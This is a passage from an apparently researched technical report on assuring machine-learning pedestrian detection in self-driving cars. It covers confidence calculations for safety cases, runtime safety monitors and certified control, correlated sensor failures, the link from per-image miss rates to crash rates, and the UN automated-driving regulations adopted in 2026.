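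One technique based on Dempster-Shafer theory gave a score of 0.801 to an argument that a system was safe from 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway then cut the score for one hazard from 0.8 to 0.05, as if the evidence about it had turned out badly. The score for the whole argument fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable, because good evidence about the other hazards masked the bad evidence about this one. When they then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.079, although the system and the evidence about it had not changed.

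With another technique, cutting confidence that the hazard analysis was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. That drop is too small, because someone who thought the hazard analysis almost worthless would not be 86% sure that the system was safe.

Graydon and Holloway accept that these cases may be unusual and that the techniques may work well on average, but they put the burden of proof on the proposers. They suggest three tests: whether different people who apply a technique to the same argument get similar results, whether equally good arguments about one system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. They also point out that a figure of unknown quality may be riskier than a verbal judgement of unknown quality, because readers tend to trust the figure more.

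Bloomfield and Rushby have since abandoned part of their own method. In 2020 they recommended the two calculations used above for the ten claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either for general use, because the result is always very low at the top of a large tree and hardly depends on what the argument is. They now choose a formula for each step according to how its subclaims support the claim above. For three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the results differ widely:

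| How the three subclaims support the claim | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about dependence | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.61 |
| All are needed, and each builds on the one before | 0.76 |
| Each deals with a separate share of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | 0.865 |
| Each independently removes doubts about the same claim | 0.997 |

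The third row uses conditional confidences: 0.89 in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 in the third if both others are true. The remaining doubt falls from 45% in the first row to 0.3% in the last, although the assessor's opinion of the three subclaims is the same. The choice of row is therefore also a judgement, and it affects the result more than any plausible adjustment to the inputs. For example, the last row would be justified if tests and a robustness proof gave independent support for a detector, but if both rely on the same labelled images, a single labelling mistake can undermine both. Bloomfield and Rushby require a side claim that the subclaims are independent, and multiply the result by the confidence in that claim. If that confidence is 90%, the last row's 0.997 becomes about 0.90.

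They say that the new method is not open to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but the formulas alone can't guarantee this. If twenty subclaims at 0.8 and one at 0.05 have equal shares of the risk, the rule for separate shares gives an average of 0.76, which masks the bad result as thoroughly as the old technique did. The protection comes from having an assessor check the logic and resolve the defeaters first, then calculate confidence only if the argument survives both steps. Bad evidence about one hazard should stop the assessment before anyone computes an average. The figures then have a smaller use, such as showing where extra evidence would help most or how much rigour a less critical system can do without.

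### Confirmation bias

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. In the official Nimrod Review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for so many years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects more generally that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

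Formal logic does not help much against bias, since a team can write a valid argument from premises it has not examined. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that a second team write a countercase, an argument that the system is not safe. The second team's job is easier in one respect, because it needs only one strong defeater, whereas the first team has to answer them all. For SMIRK, such a team would probably have calculated a separate miss rate for the construction worker, whom the out-of-distribution check often rejected.

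A search for defeaters can be done just for show. *Defeater Cards* (2026) mentions "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably doubts so weak that dismissing them makes an argument look better tested than it is. To counter this, it proposes a written record of why each doubt was raised or dismissed, the assumptions behind that judgement and the doubt's potential effect on the argument. Reviewers can then check the dismissals, because that is where a biased team would do the most harm.

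There is little experimental evidence on how well people review safety arguments. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale and later rated some of them again. A student's two ratings of the same conclusion typically differed by between 0.62 and 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. Ratings that change this much without new evidence are poor inputs for a calculation to two decimal places. However, the participants were students, and the experiment measured consistency. It did not test whether reviewers favour the system or whether a countercase would correct them. The proposers of the technique that masked the failed evidence had hoped to reduce confirmation bias by asking reviewers to rate both how sufficient and how insufficient each item was. They reported benefits from preliminary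 experience, without a controlled trial.

### Language models as critics

A language model has no stake in a project's approval and can produce objections in seconds. *CoDefeater* (2024) used two case studies to test whether using a model this way is feasible, and one of its examples of an argument open to doubt concerned a small drone's battery. An earlier proposal of the same kind had reported no empirical evaluation. The study of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo set the model a similar task. Both studies date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models, which may do better or worse.

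How a team divides the work between engineers and a language model matters more than which model it uses. An engineer can dismiss a model's foolish objection in a few minutes, but mistakes in a safety argument drafted by a model are harder to notice, because the prose is fluent and the team already hopes the system is safe. Engineers can have a program check the logic of such a draft, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies logic programming to Assurance 2.0 cases for this kind of purpose. Such a program can detect unsupported or conflicting claims, but it cannot check the facts behind them, such as whether the labellers drew a box around the woman with the bicycle.

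## The view that trust belongs in a simpler safeguard

An engineer who doubts that anyone can complete a safety argument for a pedestrian detector can try to make the car depend less on the detector. The detector stays in the car with modest assurance or none, and the main safety claim rests on a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system in use and intervenes when the car is about to break a safety condition. The monitor is conventional software, so engineers can write a specification for it and check the code against that specification.

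### Guards around an untrusted component

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that classical assurance requires engineers to understand a critical component almost completely, which is infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want to trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can assure by established methods. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthy perspective, which seeks assurance for the learned component itself. Attention has since moved from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge engineers to return to safe use.

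Aircraft makers already work this way. The Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. In the general arrangement, which engineers call Simplex, a sophisticated controller normally runs the system, and a simple one takes over when the system reaches the edge of the region from which the simple controller can still recover it.

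For a car, the simple controller might only brake. Suppose the brakes act after half a second and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h the car stops in about 23 metres, so the monitor must trigger braking once an object in the car's path is that close.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, the Adelard report for the British defence laboratory, ask whether such a monitor is feasible at all. Engineers need to find a region of operation that is both safe and useful, and to describe it in terms that are easier to assure than the network. The monitor also has to detect the edge of that region in time to recover. The template has three types of guard:

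- An environment guard checks the conditions, for example with a photocell that detects when it is too dark.
- A health guard looks for signs that the network is unstable, such as an answer that flips when the image changes slightly.
- A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against fixed limits.

Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example, because a learned guard might be as hard to verify as the sensor it protects.

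### A monitor that needs no definition of a pedestrian

A braking monitor can avoid the sceptics' problem if it only has to detect that something is in the path. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows why this can be enough. A safe route stays outside the area each obstacle occupies, which is the same as staying outside their combined area. A program that knows the combined area does not need to know which part is a person and which is a skip.

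Their monitor uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A conventional geometric program separates out the points on the ground and groups the rest into obstacles. If the neural network has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the safety layer takes corrective action. The program processes about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds on one processor core.

Engineers can also state in advance what this program will detect. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) derived strict bounds on what it detects and noted that nobody had yet done so for a neural network. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the bounds to air taxis and gives the simplified rule that the program always detects an obstacle when two neighbouring laser points return from it. To meet this rule, an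 obstacle must be too large to fit between the beams.

This rule can be turned into a speed limit. Suppose the beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically. An obstacle always catches two of them if it is at least twice as tall as the gap between beams, so:

guaranteed distance = height ÷ (2 × tan 0.4°)

With the brakes described above, the results are:

| Obstacle | Height | Guaranteed distance | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
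|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.7 m | 122 m | 127 km/h |
| Small child | 0.9 m | 64 m | 90 km/h |
| Person lying on the road | 0.25 m | 18 m | 43 km/h |

These figures are for an ideal sensor. A real limit also depends on the lidar's range and the obstacle's width. The original bounds are for obstacles with flat surfaces, such as boxes, so someone would have to show that they also hold for people. But an assessor can check every step from the beam spacing to the speed, which nobody can do for SMIRK's 7% target.

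Bansal and colleagues also surveyed fatal crashes under automated control. They list four with public investigation reports, and in each the system failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it. They caution that this did not necessarily cause each crash.

### The monitor has to perceive too

The main objection is that a monitor cannot prevent a collision with something it fails to detect, and detecting the right things brings back much of the original difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this for self-driving cars. They conclude that both perspectives are needed because guards for such vehicles can rarely do without learned perception.

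Predicting movement is probably the hardest part. A car at 50 km/h takes about 2.8 seconds to stop, and in that time a walking person covers nearly four metres. A monitor that reacts only to objects already in the lane will brake too late for someone who steps off the kerb, but one that reacts to anything that could reach the lane will brake for everyone on the pavement. It will also brake for lamp posts, because a program that does not classify objects cannot distinguish a lamp post from a person standing still. Bansal and colleagues accept that classification helps with prediction, but argue that avoiding obstacles does not strictly require it.

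The Tempe crash shows both an advantage and a limit of a simpler monitor. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed her class, and a monitor that didn't classify objects would have had no reason to discard them. But 1.5 seconds before impact, she was still only partly in the car's lane. The car was then about 29 metres away and, with the brakes assumed here, needed about 40 metres to stop. A monitor that braked only then would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 26. To avoid the collision, it would have had to track her steady walk and predict her path, which takes more code but no definition of a pedestrian.

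False alarms limit how cautious the monitor can be. If it makes ten decisions a second and wrongly brakes on one in a million, the car will brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. The monitor also needs to know where the road goes, or on a bend it will brake for a parked car that is straight ahead but not in its path. Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous guards as a defeater, since sudden braking can itself cause a crash.

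In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) present the objection as a trade-off, arguing that a monitor with its own simple perception cannot be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. Verifiable means small enough to prove correct, tolerant means intervening only when there is real danger, and sensitive means preventing collisions across a wide range of conditions.

Jackson and colleagues give the example of snow, which reflects laser pulses. A simple monitor could brake if 10% of the points ahead are too close, but it would miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. If it waited until 90% were too close, it would miss far more, and they expect that heavy snow would still set it off. A program that recognises snowflakes would do better but be much harder to verify.

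### Making the complex system prove its case

Certified Control, the alternative that Jackson and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The complex software must send the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, a selection of raw sensor readings and, if necessary, an explanation of how to interpret them. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the complex software can choose among them but cannot alter them. If the monitor rejects the certificate, it blocks the action.

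In the snow example, the controller filters out the snowflakes and submits the remaining lidar points as evidence that the lane is clear. The monitor checks that:

1. every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance;
2. the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane;
3. no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

Suppose the largest permitted gap in a row is 10 cm. Any obstacle wider than that must contain at least one of the points. If the obstacle were within the stopping distance, that point would be too close and the certificate would fail. The monitor does not have to recognise snowflakes, because if the controller removes the points from such an obstacle by mistake, it leaves too wide a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

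The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. When the team altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out fallen branches, represented by plastic cables, the monitor rejected the certificate. These were demonstrations, and the team published no error rates. The tests also don't show how the method would work on an open road, where laser pulses that hit nothing don't return and the controller may have too few points to submit.

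The monitor took 32 lines of code and the controller took 2,162, but 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries. The other 98 lines were written to generate certificates, and are about three times as long as the monitor. The difference would be much larger in a real car, because the controller would include neural networks.

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification, and they used an automated prover, Z3, to check the geometric argument for rows of up to 99 points. Their statement of what the specification guarantees still contains a small error. They claim that no obstacle can escape if it is taller than the permitted distance between rows plus the permitted deviation of a point from its row. With rows 20 cm apart and a deviation of 5 cm, that is 25 cm. But the points in one row could all be 5 cm low and those in the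 row above 5 cm high, leaving a 30 cm gap. The claim should count the deviation twice. Z3 could not have caught the mistake, because the team gave it only the one-dimensional case.

Jackson and colleagues applied the same idea to lane markings, using recordings from a real driver-assistance system. The monitor caught several wrongly placed lines, but it failed when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. They consider this certificate less trustworthy than the lidar one, because lane markings are a social convention and an obstacle is a physical object.

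The lidar certificate has limits. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin object that stands between the lidar points. The lidar, brakes and steering must still work correctly. The small car's software did not yet sign its sensor readings, although timing tests suggested that a simple scheme could sign and verify 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds. Each certificate covers only one moment, so it does not account for a person about to enter the lane.

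### Less demanding claims for the monitor

Defenders can reply that a monitor is worth having even if it prevents only some collisions. Jackson and colleagues make this point about existing emergency-braking systems, which may brake too late to avoid a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection that fail in different ways. These layers can include guards without high assurance.

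A developer can also make the monitor's task easier by restricting where the car drives. A geofence, which confines a vehicle to an approved area, needs only the vehicle's position and a map. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss micro-ODDs, small parts of the operational design domain with their own evidence about how well perception works. On a bus lane with fences on both sides, for example, a monitor could stop the vehicle for any object. Each restriction makes the service less useful, and the car has to detect when it leaves the part of the domain it was approved for.

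### When two channels fail together

Even a fallible monitor seems to make the numbers much better. Suppose the detector and the monitor each miss one pedestrian encounter in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

But the two may fail for the same reason. Heavy rain can blur the camera's image and scatter the laser's light, and a dark coat gives a camera little contrast at dusk and may also reflect less of a laser pulse. If a tenth of each channel's misses come from causes that defeat both, the probability becomes:

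(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001, or one in 10,000

That is 100 times worse. Improving either channel on the encounters where it fails alone would hardly help, because nearly all joint misses now come from shared causes. To keep the joint rate below two in a million, no more than about one miss in 1,000 could have a shared cause.

Adding more sensors does not remove the difficulty. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects all five, the vote misses about 1.6% of objects instead of 0.9%. They want evidence that the sensors fail independently or, more realistically, a limit on how far the failures depend on each other.

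Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can validate an assumption of independent failure. Testers could count joint misses directly, but by the 3 ÷ n rule they would need three million encounters without a joint miss to support a claimed rate of one in a million. Different kinds of sensor and separate computers make shared causes of failure less likely, but don't show how likely the remaining ones are.

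A very simple monitor allows another kind of calculation that does not assume independence. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the monitor is perfect within its stated limits, so that it never misses an obstacle of the guaranteed size and distance. If the monitor is perfect, the two channels never both miss such an obstacle. If it is not, they cannot both miss more often than the detector misses alone. With a detector that misses one encounter in 1,000, the expected joint rate is at most:

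0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

This holds regardless of which causes of failure the channels share. It is the best numerical argument for a small, provable monitor, because nobody could be 99% confident that a neural network is perfect. But it covers only obstacles within the limits. If 2% of pedestrians are outside them, perhaps because they are lying down or standing in a dip, only the detector can catch them. These pedestrians add about two misses per 100,000 encounters if the detector does as well on them as on everyone else, and it will probably do worse.

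### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor could check for images unlike those the detector learned from, instead of watching the road. The car could slow down or hand over to the driver when the monitor finds such an image. SMIRK's out-of-distribution check was a monitor of this kind.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a network that learns to report its own confidence. During training, the program mixes the network's prediction *P* with the true answer *T*, according to the confidence *c* that the network reports:

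scored answer = cP + (1 − c)T

Low confidence moves the scored answer towards the truth, so the network scores better when it outputs low confidence on images it would get wrong. A penalty for low confidence stops it from doing this on every image. The resulting confidence value, *c*, is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing and repeat the work whenever they retrain the network.

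Another method makes many random changes to the image features that most influenced a network's answer and counts how often the answer stays the same. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend this only as a health guard, because a network can give a stable answer to an image unlike anything in its training set.

Any such method has theoretical limits. The monitor learns from familiar images and has to separate them from unfamiliar ones that may come from anywhere. If the two groups overlap, perfect separation is impossible. At a distance, a pedestrian and someone on an electric scooter might produce the same few pixels, and no rule can sort identical images into different groups. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems, but also finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice.

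*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that OOD detection is not always learnable, even when the groups do not overlap. This remains true under a weaker standard that lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. That standard does make several other cases learnable, and the paper gives working algorithms for them. The theorems therefore rule out a method that works for every possible kind of unfamiliar image. A method may still work for a particular camera on particular roads, but only tests can show how well.

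The measured benefits in working systems are modest. SMIRK's check removed most false alarms but caused many more misses, and the check on TaxiNet, the network for taxiing aircraft, improved accuracy only slightly. Neither result shows how often such a monitor would recognise a new kind of road user.

These monitors must also rarely flag ordinary images by mistake. If a car takes ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Waiting for several flags in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay the response to a real danger.

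### Hazards with and without a simple safeguard

Whether engineers can move trust from the detector to a safeguard depends on what the safeguard would have to measure.

| Hazard | What the safeguard must establish | Is a simple safeguard available? |
|---|---|---|
| The car goes too fast for its domain | Its own speed | Yes |
| The car leaves its approved area | Its position on a map | Yes, if the positioning is reliable |
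| A person is standing in the lane | That an object of sufficient size is there | Yes, at speeds that suit the sensor's guaranteed distance |
| A person is lying in the lane | That a low object is there | Only at low speeds |
| A person is walking steadily towards the lane | An object's speed and direction | Probably, with some tracking software |
| A person at the kerb may step out | What the person will do next | No |
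| A child is hidden behind a van | That someone is there, with no line of sight | No |
| The car brakes for a paper bag | What the object is | No |

For people at the kerb and behind the van, the only simple measure is to drive slowly. Someone standing one metre from the car's path can reach it at walking pace in 0.7 seconds, and the brakes take half a second to act. To guarantee stopping within those 0.7 seconds, the car would have to pass at less than 5 km/h. A car that passed everyone on a pavement this slowly would be useless in a town. A useful car has to rely on predictions of who is likely to step out, and at present those come from learned components.

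## The view that the whole system should be judged, not the learned part

A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 may be good enough for a shuttle that crosses a car park at walking pace, but far too weak for a car on a fast road at night. Engineers who take the system view conclude that no detector is safe or unsafe on its own, because its accuracy matters only through its effect on the harm the vehicle can do.

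On this view, sceptics should ask for a specification of the whole system, not of the learned component. Nobody can define "pedestrian" completely, but anyone can write down that the car must not hit people it could have avoided by braking in time. An average score for the detector also counts every miss equally, even though missing someone on a distant pavement is usually harmless and missing someone 20 metres ahead may kill them. One detector can therefore be much more dangerous than another with the same miss rate.

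Even under the system view, engineers who want to judge a car before it has driven very far need to know how often errors in the detector would lead to crashes.

### From a crash rate to single images

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) set out an argument that connects claims about a component to claims about the whole vehicle. They found that published safety cases leave this step out. For example, the Adelard templates include sample claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a component correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The templates do not explain how the component's accuracy affects the vehicle's crash rate.

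The linking argument starts from the hazard analysis, which lists situations where the wrong behaviour by the car would cause a crash. For each situation, engineers work out which sequences of perception errors would produce that behaviour. They then calculate:

crash rate from one hazard ≤ exposure × misperception rate × crash probability

Exposure is how often the situation arises. The misperception rate is how often the component makes a harmful sequence of errors in that situation, and the crash probability is how often such a sequence leads to a crash. Engineers can split the misperception rate by conditions such as rain or crowding, which make errors more likely without changing how the car has to drive.

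Engineers can treat the sum of the rates for all the hazards as a risk budget, which must include an allowance for hazards that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this allowance on a US government list of scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles, which leaves 0.6%. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers. The Tempe crash is a reason to doubt that, because the car's software discarded its record of where a woman had been when it reclassified her as a cyclist, an error a human driver would not make.

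### Fourteen missed images

The worked example concerns a car stopped ahead, though the same reasoning would apply to a person standing in the lane. The component is PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data. It runs in a vehicle with a top speed of 40 km/h, in clear summer daylight in a small German city. The calculation has five steps:

1. The vehicle should start to brake comfortably about 35 metres from the stopped car, so that it halts 4 metres short. At ten images a second, this takes up to 55 images.
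2. The shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five images. It starts 19.65 metres from the stopped car, and the vehicle accelerates hard throughout it.
3. A tracking program remembers the stopped car and drops it only after nine misses in a row. The detector must therefore miss it in at least 9 + 5 = 14 images.
4. The team measures how often the detector misses the car ahead in test images, and adds a margin for sampling error. This gives an upper limit, *p*, on the miss rate.
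5. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 images is:

Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

Here C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* images contain the misses. The results are:

| Scene | Highest share of scenes | Test images | Measured miss rate | Upper limit on miss rate | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
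| Crowded | 4.3% | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

The probability, weighted by the shares, is about one in 10,000 for each stopped car. Salay and colleagues then assume the worst, that every junction has a stopped car and every run of 14 misses ends in a crash. With a junction every 500 metres, a vehicle at top speed meets 80 stopped cars an hour. The limit is therefore about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 125 hours. They express it as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second, which makes the risk look much smaller.

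One crash every 125 hours at 40 km/h is about 320 crashes per million miles from a single hazard, over three times the 89 in the sample claim. The figure is an upper limit, so the vehicle may do much better, but a maker could not use this argument to support the claim. The arithmetic does help the maker see where to work next.

Nearly nine-tenths of the limit comes from crowded scenes, although the detector did slightly better in them than elsewhere. The team had only 67 crowded images, so the margin for sampling error was large. If the team had as many crowded images as ordinary ones and measured the same miss rate, the whole limit would fall to about a ninth. The team would gain more from collecting those images than from most improvements to the network.

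Salay and colleagues also calculate the margin from a bell curve, which is inaccurate for a sample with only three misses (4.5% of 67 images). An exact calculation at the same confidence puts the upper limit on the miss rate in crowds at about 15%, not 11%. That raises the upper limit on the whole vehicle's crash rate about 16-fold, to one crash every eight hours.

### Where the link can fail

The example depends heavily on the misses being independent. Salay and colleagues accept that they are not independent for unusual vehicles, because a detector that misses one image of such a vehicle will probably miss the rest. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 had a shape the detector never recognised, those vehicles alone would add 0.001 to the probability of a harmful run of misses, which is ten times the original figure.

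The threshold of 14 images is flawed too, because it assumes that the tracking program is already tracking the stopped car. If the car comes into view around a bend just as braking should begin, the program has no earlier detections to use. After 12 missed images, the vehicle has travelled 13 metres at full speed, and even its hardest braking can't prevent a collision. The mistake would be in the analysis of the vehicle, so no test of the detector would reveal it.

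An assessor can find and correct these faults, but can't check SMIRK's 7% limit in the same way because it has no link to a crash rate. A linking argument also leads to better test metrics. The team in the example counted only misses of the car directly ahead and ignored errors about everything else in the scene.

### What the new UN regulations ask for

International rules for self-driving vehicles are now based on judging the whole system. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They cover systems that perform the entire driving task, including those that need a human ready to take over.

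Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the core of both texts as a documented safety case of claims, arguments and evidence. An authority or designated assessor reviews it. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft set no single performance figure that every vehicle had to reach. The manufacturer therefore has to work out and justify how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

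The law firm Bennett Jones, in a summary on Mondaq, lists the main duties:

- The maker must run an audited safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures by which it finds and controls risks, for the whole life of the product. The duty extends to suppliers and software developers.
- The evidence must come from simulation, closed tracks and real roads.
- Vehicles must record safety data. The maker must report critical events promptly and send performance data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain.
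- It must be possible to disable the driving system remotely and keep it off until someone authorises its return.

Gardner (2026) stresses in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single validation method is enough. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), virtual test tools must also meet strict credibility criteria. A safety case that relied on one simulator, as SMIRK's did, would need considerable justification.

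The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver" rather than a numerical threshold. A draft amendment to the official guidance, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a general concept. Under the draft, makers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no single approach counts as better than another. One maker might use crash statistics and another a model of how quickly an attentive driver reacts. The choice matters because ordinary crash statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a fleet could match the average death rate and still be less safe than a careful driver.

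Bennett Jones's summary has the heading "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but the text describes an assumption that the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. A prohibition would be a rule the maker must follow, while an assumption only limits the cases the framework covers. Under either reading, a maker can still retrain a network at its own premises and send it to its cars as an update.

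Some of the drafting of Regulation No. 185 is unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle regulations, a British paper from September 2026 found requirements in it with no matching provision for assessing them. Another British paper examines whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle that carries it, which would spare a supplier from repeating the assessment for every model of car. But the paper notes that the requirements would be difficult to divide and that it is unclear who would be legally responsible, and it proposes that validation should still take place in vehicles. Even a complete driving system is hard to judge separately from the car, because it uses the car's brakes and sensors.

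### When the regulations take effect

Reports have given different dates, partly because the two texts follow different treaties. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month, while Gardner, writing in July, said the timing was unconfirmed. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the timetable for Regulation No. 185. The Secretary-General notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027.

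The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains the other route in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A favourable vote formally establishes a Global Technical Regulation, and each party then starts its own process to bring some or all of it into national law. A party that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing. Bennett Jones expected the global regulation to enter into force about a month after formal notification, but manufacturers will have to follow it only where a country has written it into its own rules.

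| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | EU members, Japan, South Korea | United States, Canada, China |
| Effect | Binding on parties that apply it; they recognise each other's approvals | A common standard that each country decides how to adopt |
| Timing | In force around 30 January 2027, unless too many parties object | Established by the vote of June 2026; enforceable only through national rules |

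National versions may differ. In the session reports that accompany UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China's representative described a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The guidance is also running late. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) sets out a timetable for possible adoption in March 2027, so approval authorities could receive their first applications under Regulation No. 185 before there is agreed guidance on how to interpret it.

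### What a fleet's crash record can show

Once a fleet is on the road, its crash record measures harm directly. Counting collisions doesn't require defining a pedestrian, labeling images or multiplying a chain of probabilities. But the count means little without a fair benchmark, which should come from human drivers using similar vehicles on the same kinds of road at similar times of day. The two sides must also count crashes in the same way, because a company that reports every scrape will look worse than drivers who call the police only after serious collisions.

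Injuries are common enough that such a comparison becomes informative fairly soon. Suppose a fleet has 40 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 200. That is an 80% reduction, with a 95% interval from about 73% to 86%. Luck is very unlikely to explain so large a difference, though a poor benchmark might.

Deaths are much rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in America. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without one. By the 3 ÷ n rule, driving that far without a death supports only the claim that the fleet's death rate is below about 2.75 times the human rate.

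The result for injuries may not hold for deaths, because the two may come from different kinds of crash. A cautious car might prevent nearly all minor collisions at junctions, which cause many injuries and few deaths, but be little better than people at seeing a pedestrian on a dark, fast road. Its injury rate would fall sharply while its death rate barely changed. Counting each kind of crash separately helps, but only if each group has enough crashes to compare.

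### What retraining does to the evidence

A crash record has to start again after retraining, just as tests of a detector alone do. If a fleet drives 5 million miles a month and the maker installs a retrained network every month, no version drives more than 5 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance supports an upper limit of only 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate. To count miles driven by earlier versions, the maker has to argue that the new version is no worse than the last, and replaying recorded encounters can't show this for situations missing from the recordings.

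A linking argument is easier to update when the network is retrained. Salay and colleagues point out that most of it depends on the task and not on the particular network. The team has to test the new network for its rates of harmful misses, and a program can then recalculate the figures that depend on them. The list of hazards and the test images stay the same. This advantage is lost if the maker also changes the rest of the vehicle, since a new tracking program or stronger brakes would alter the threshold of 14 images. If the car starts to avoid busy roads because its detector does badly there, the exposure changes as well.

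Regulators have not settled how to treat updates. The work list for the second phase of the UN regulations includes system updates and the thresholds that apply to them. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI Management System", which would regulate how a company handles its data, development, testing, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this would avoid both product-specific AI tests and a new approval for each model update. This would make frequent improvement practical, but regulators would have to trust the process behind a network they have not examined.

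### One network from camera to steering

Some developers train a single network, called an end-to-end system, to take in sensor data and decide how the car should move, with no separate detector in between. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a Japanese paper from October 2026 lists flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps among the benefits. It also lists concerns that the system's decisions are opaque, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find.

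Most of the evidence discussed so far needs a component whose output means "there is a pedestrian here". An end-to-end system has no such output, so its safety case can't include a target miss rate of 7%, a limit on position error or a rule that the predicted box must cover the person. The network may respond to people very well, but its engineers can measure this only by what the car does.

Judging the whole system requires more testing. To show directly that a car fails at fewer than one stopped vehicle in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. Salay and colleagues reached a failure rate of that size from 1,546 images, because they could measure misses in single images and calculate how often 14 would occur together. Their calculation assumed that misses were independent, which is often false, so direct tests would be more trustworthy. But many teams could never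 run enough of them, especially in situations too dangerous to stage.

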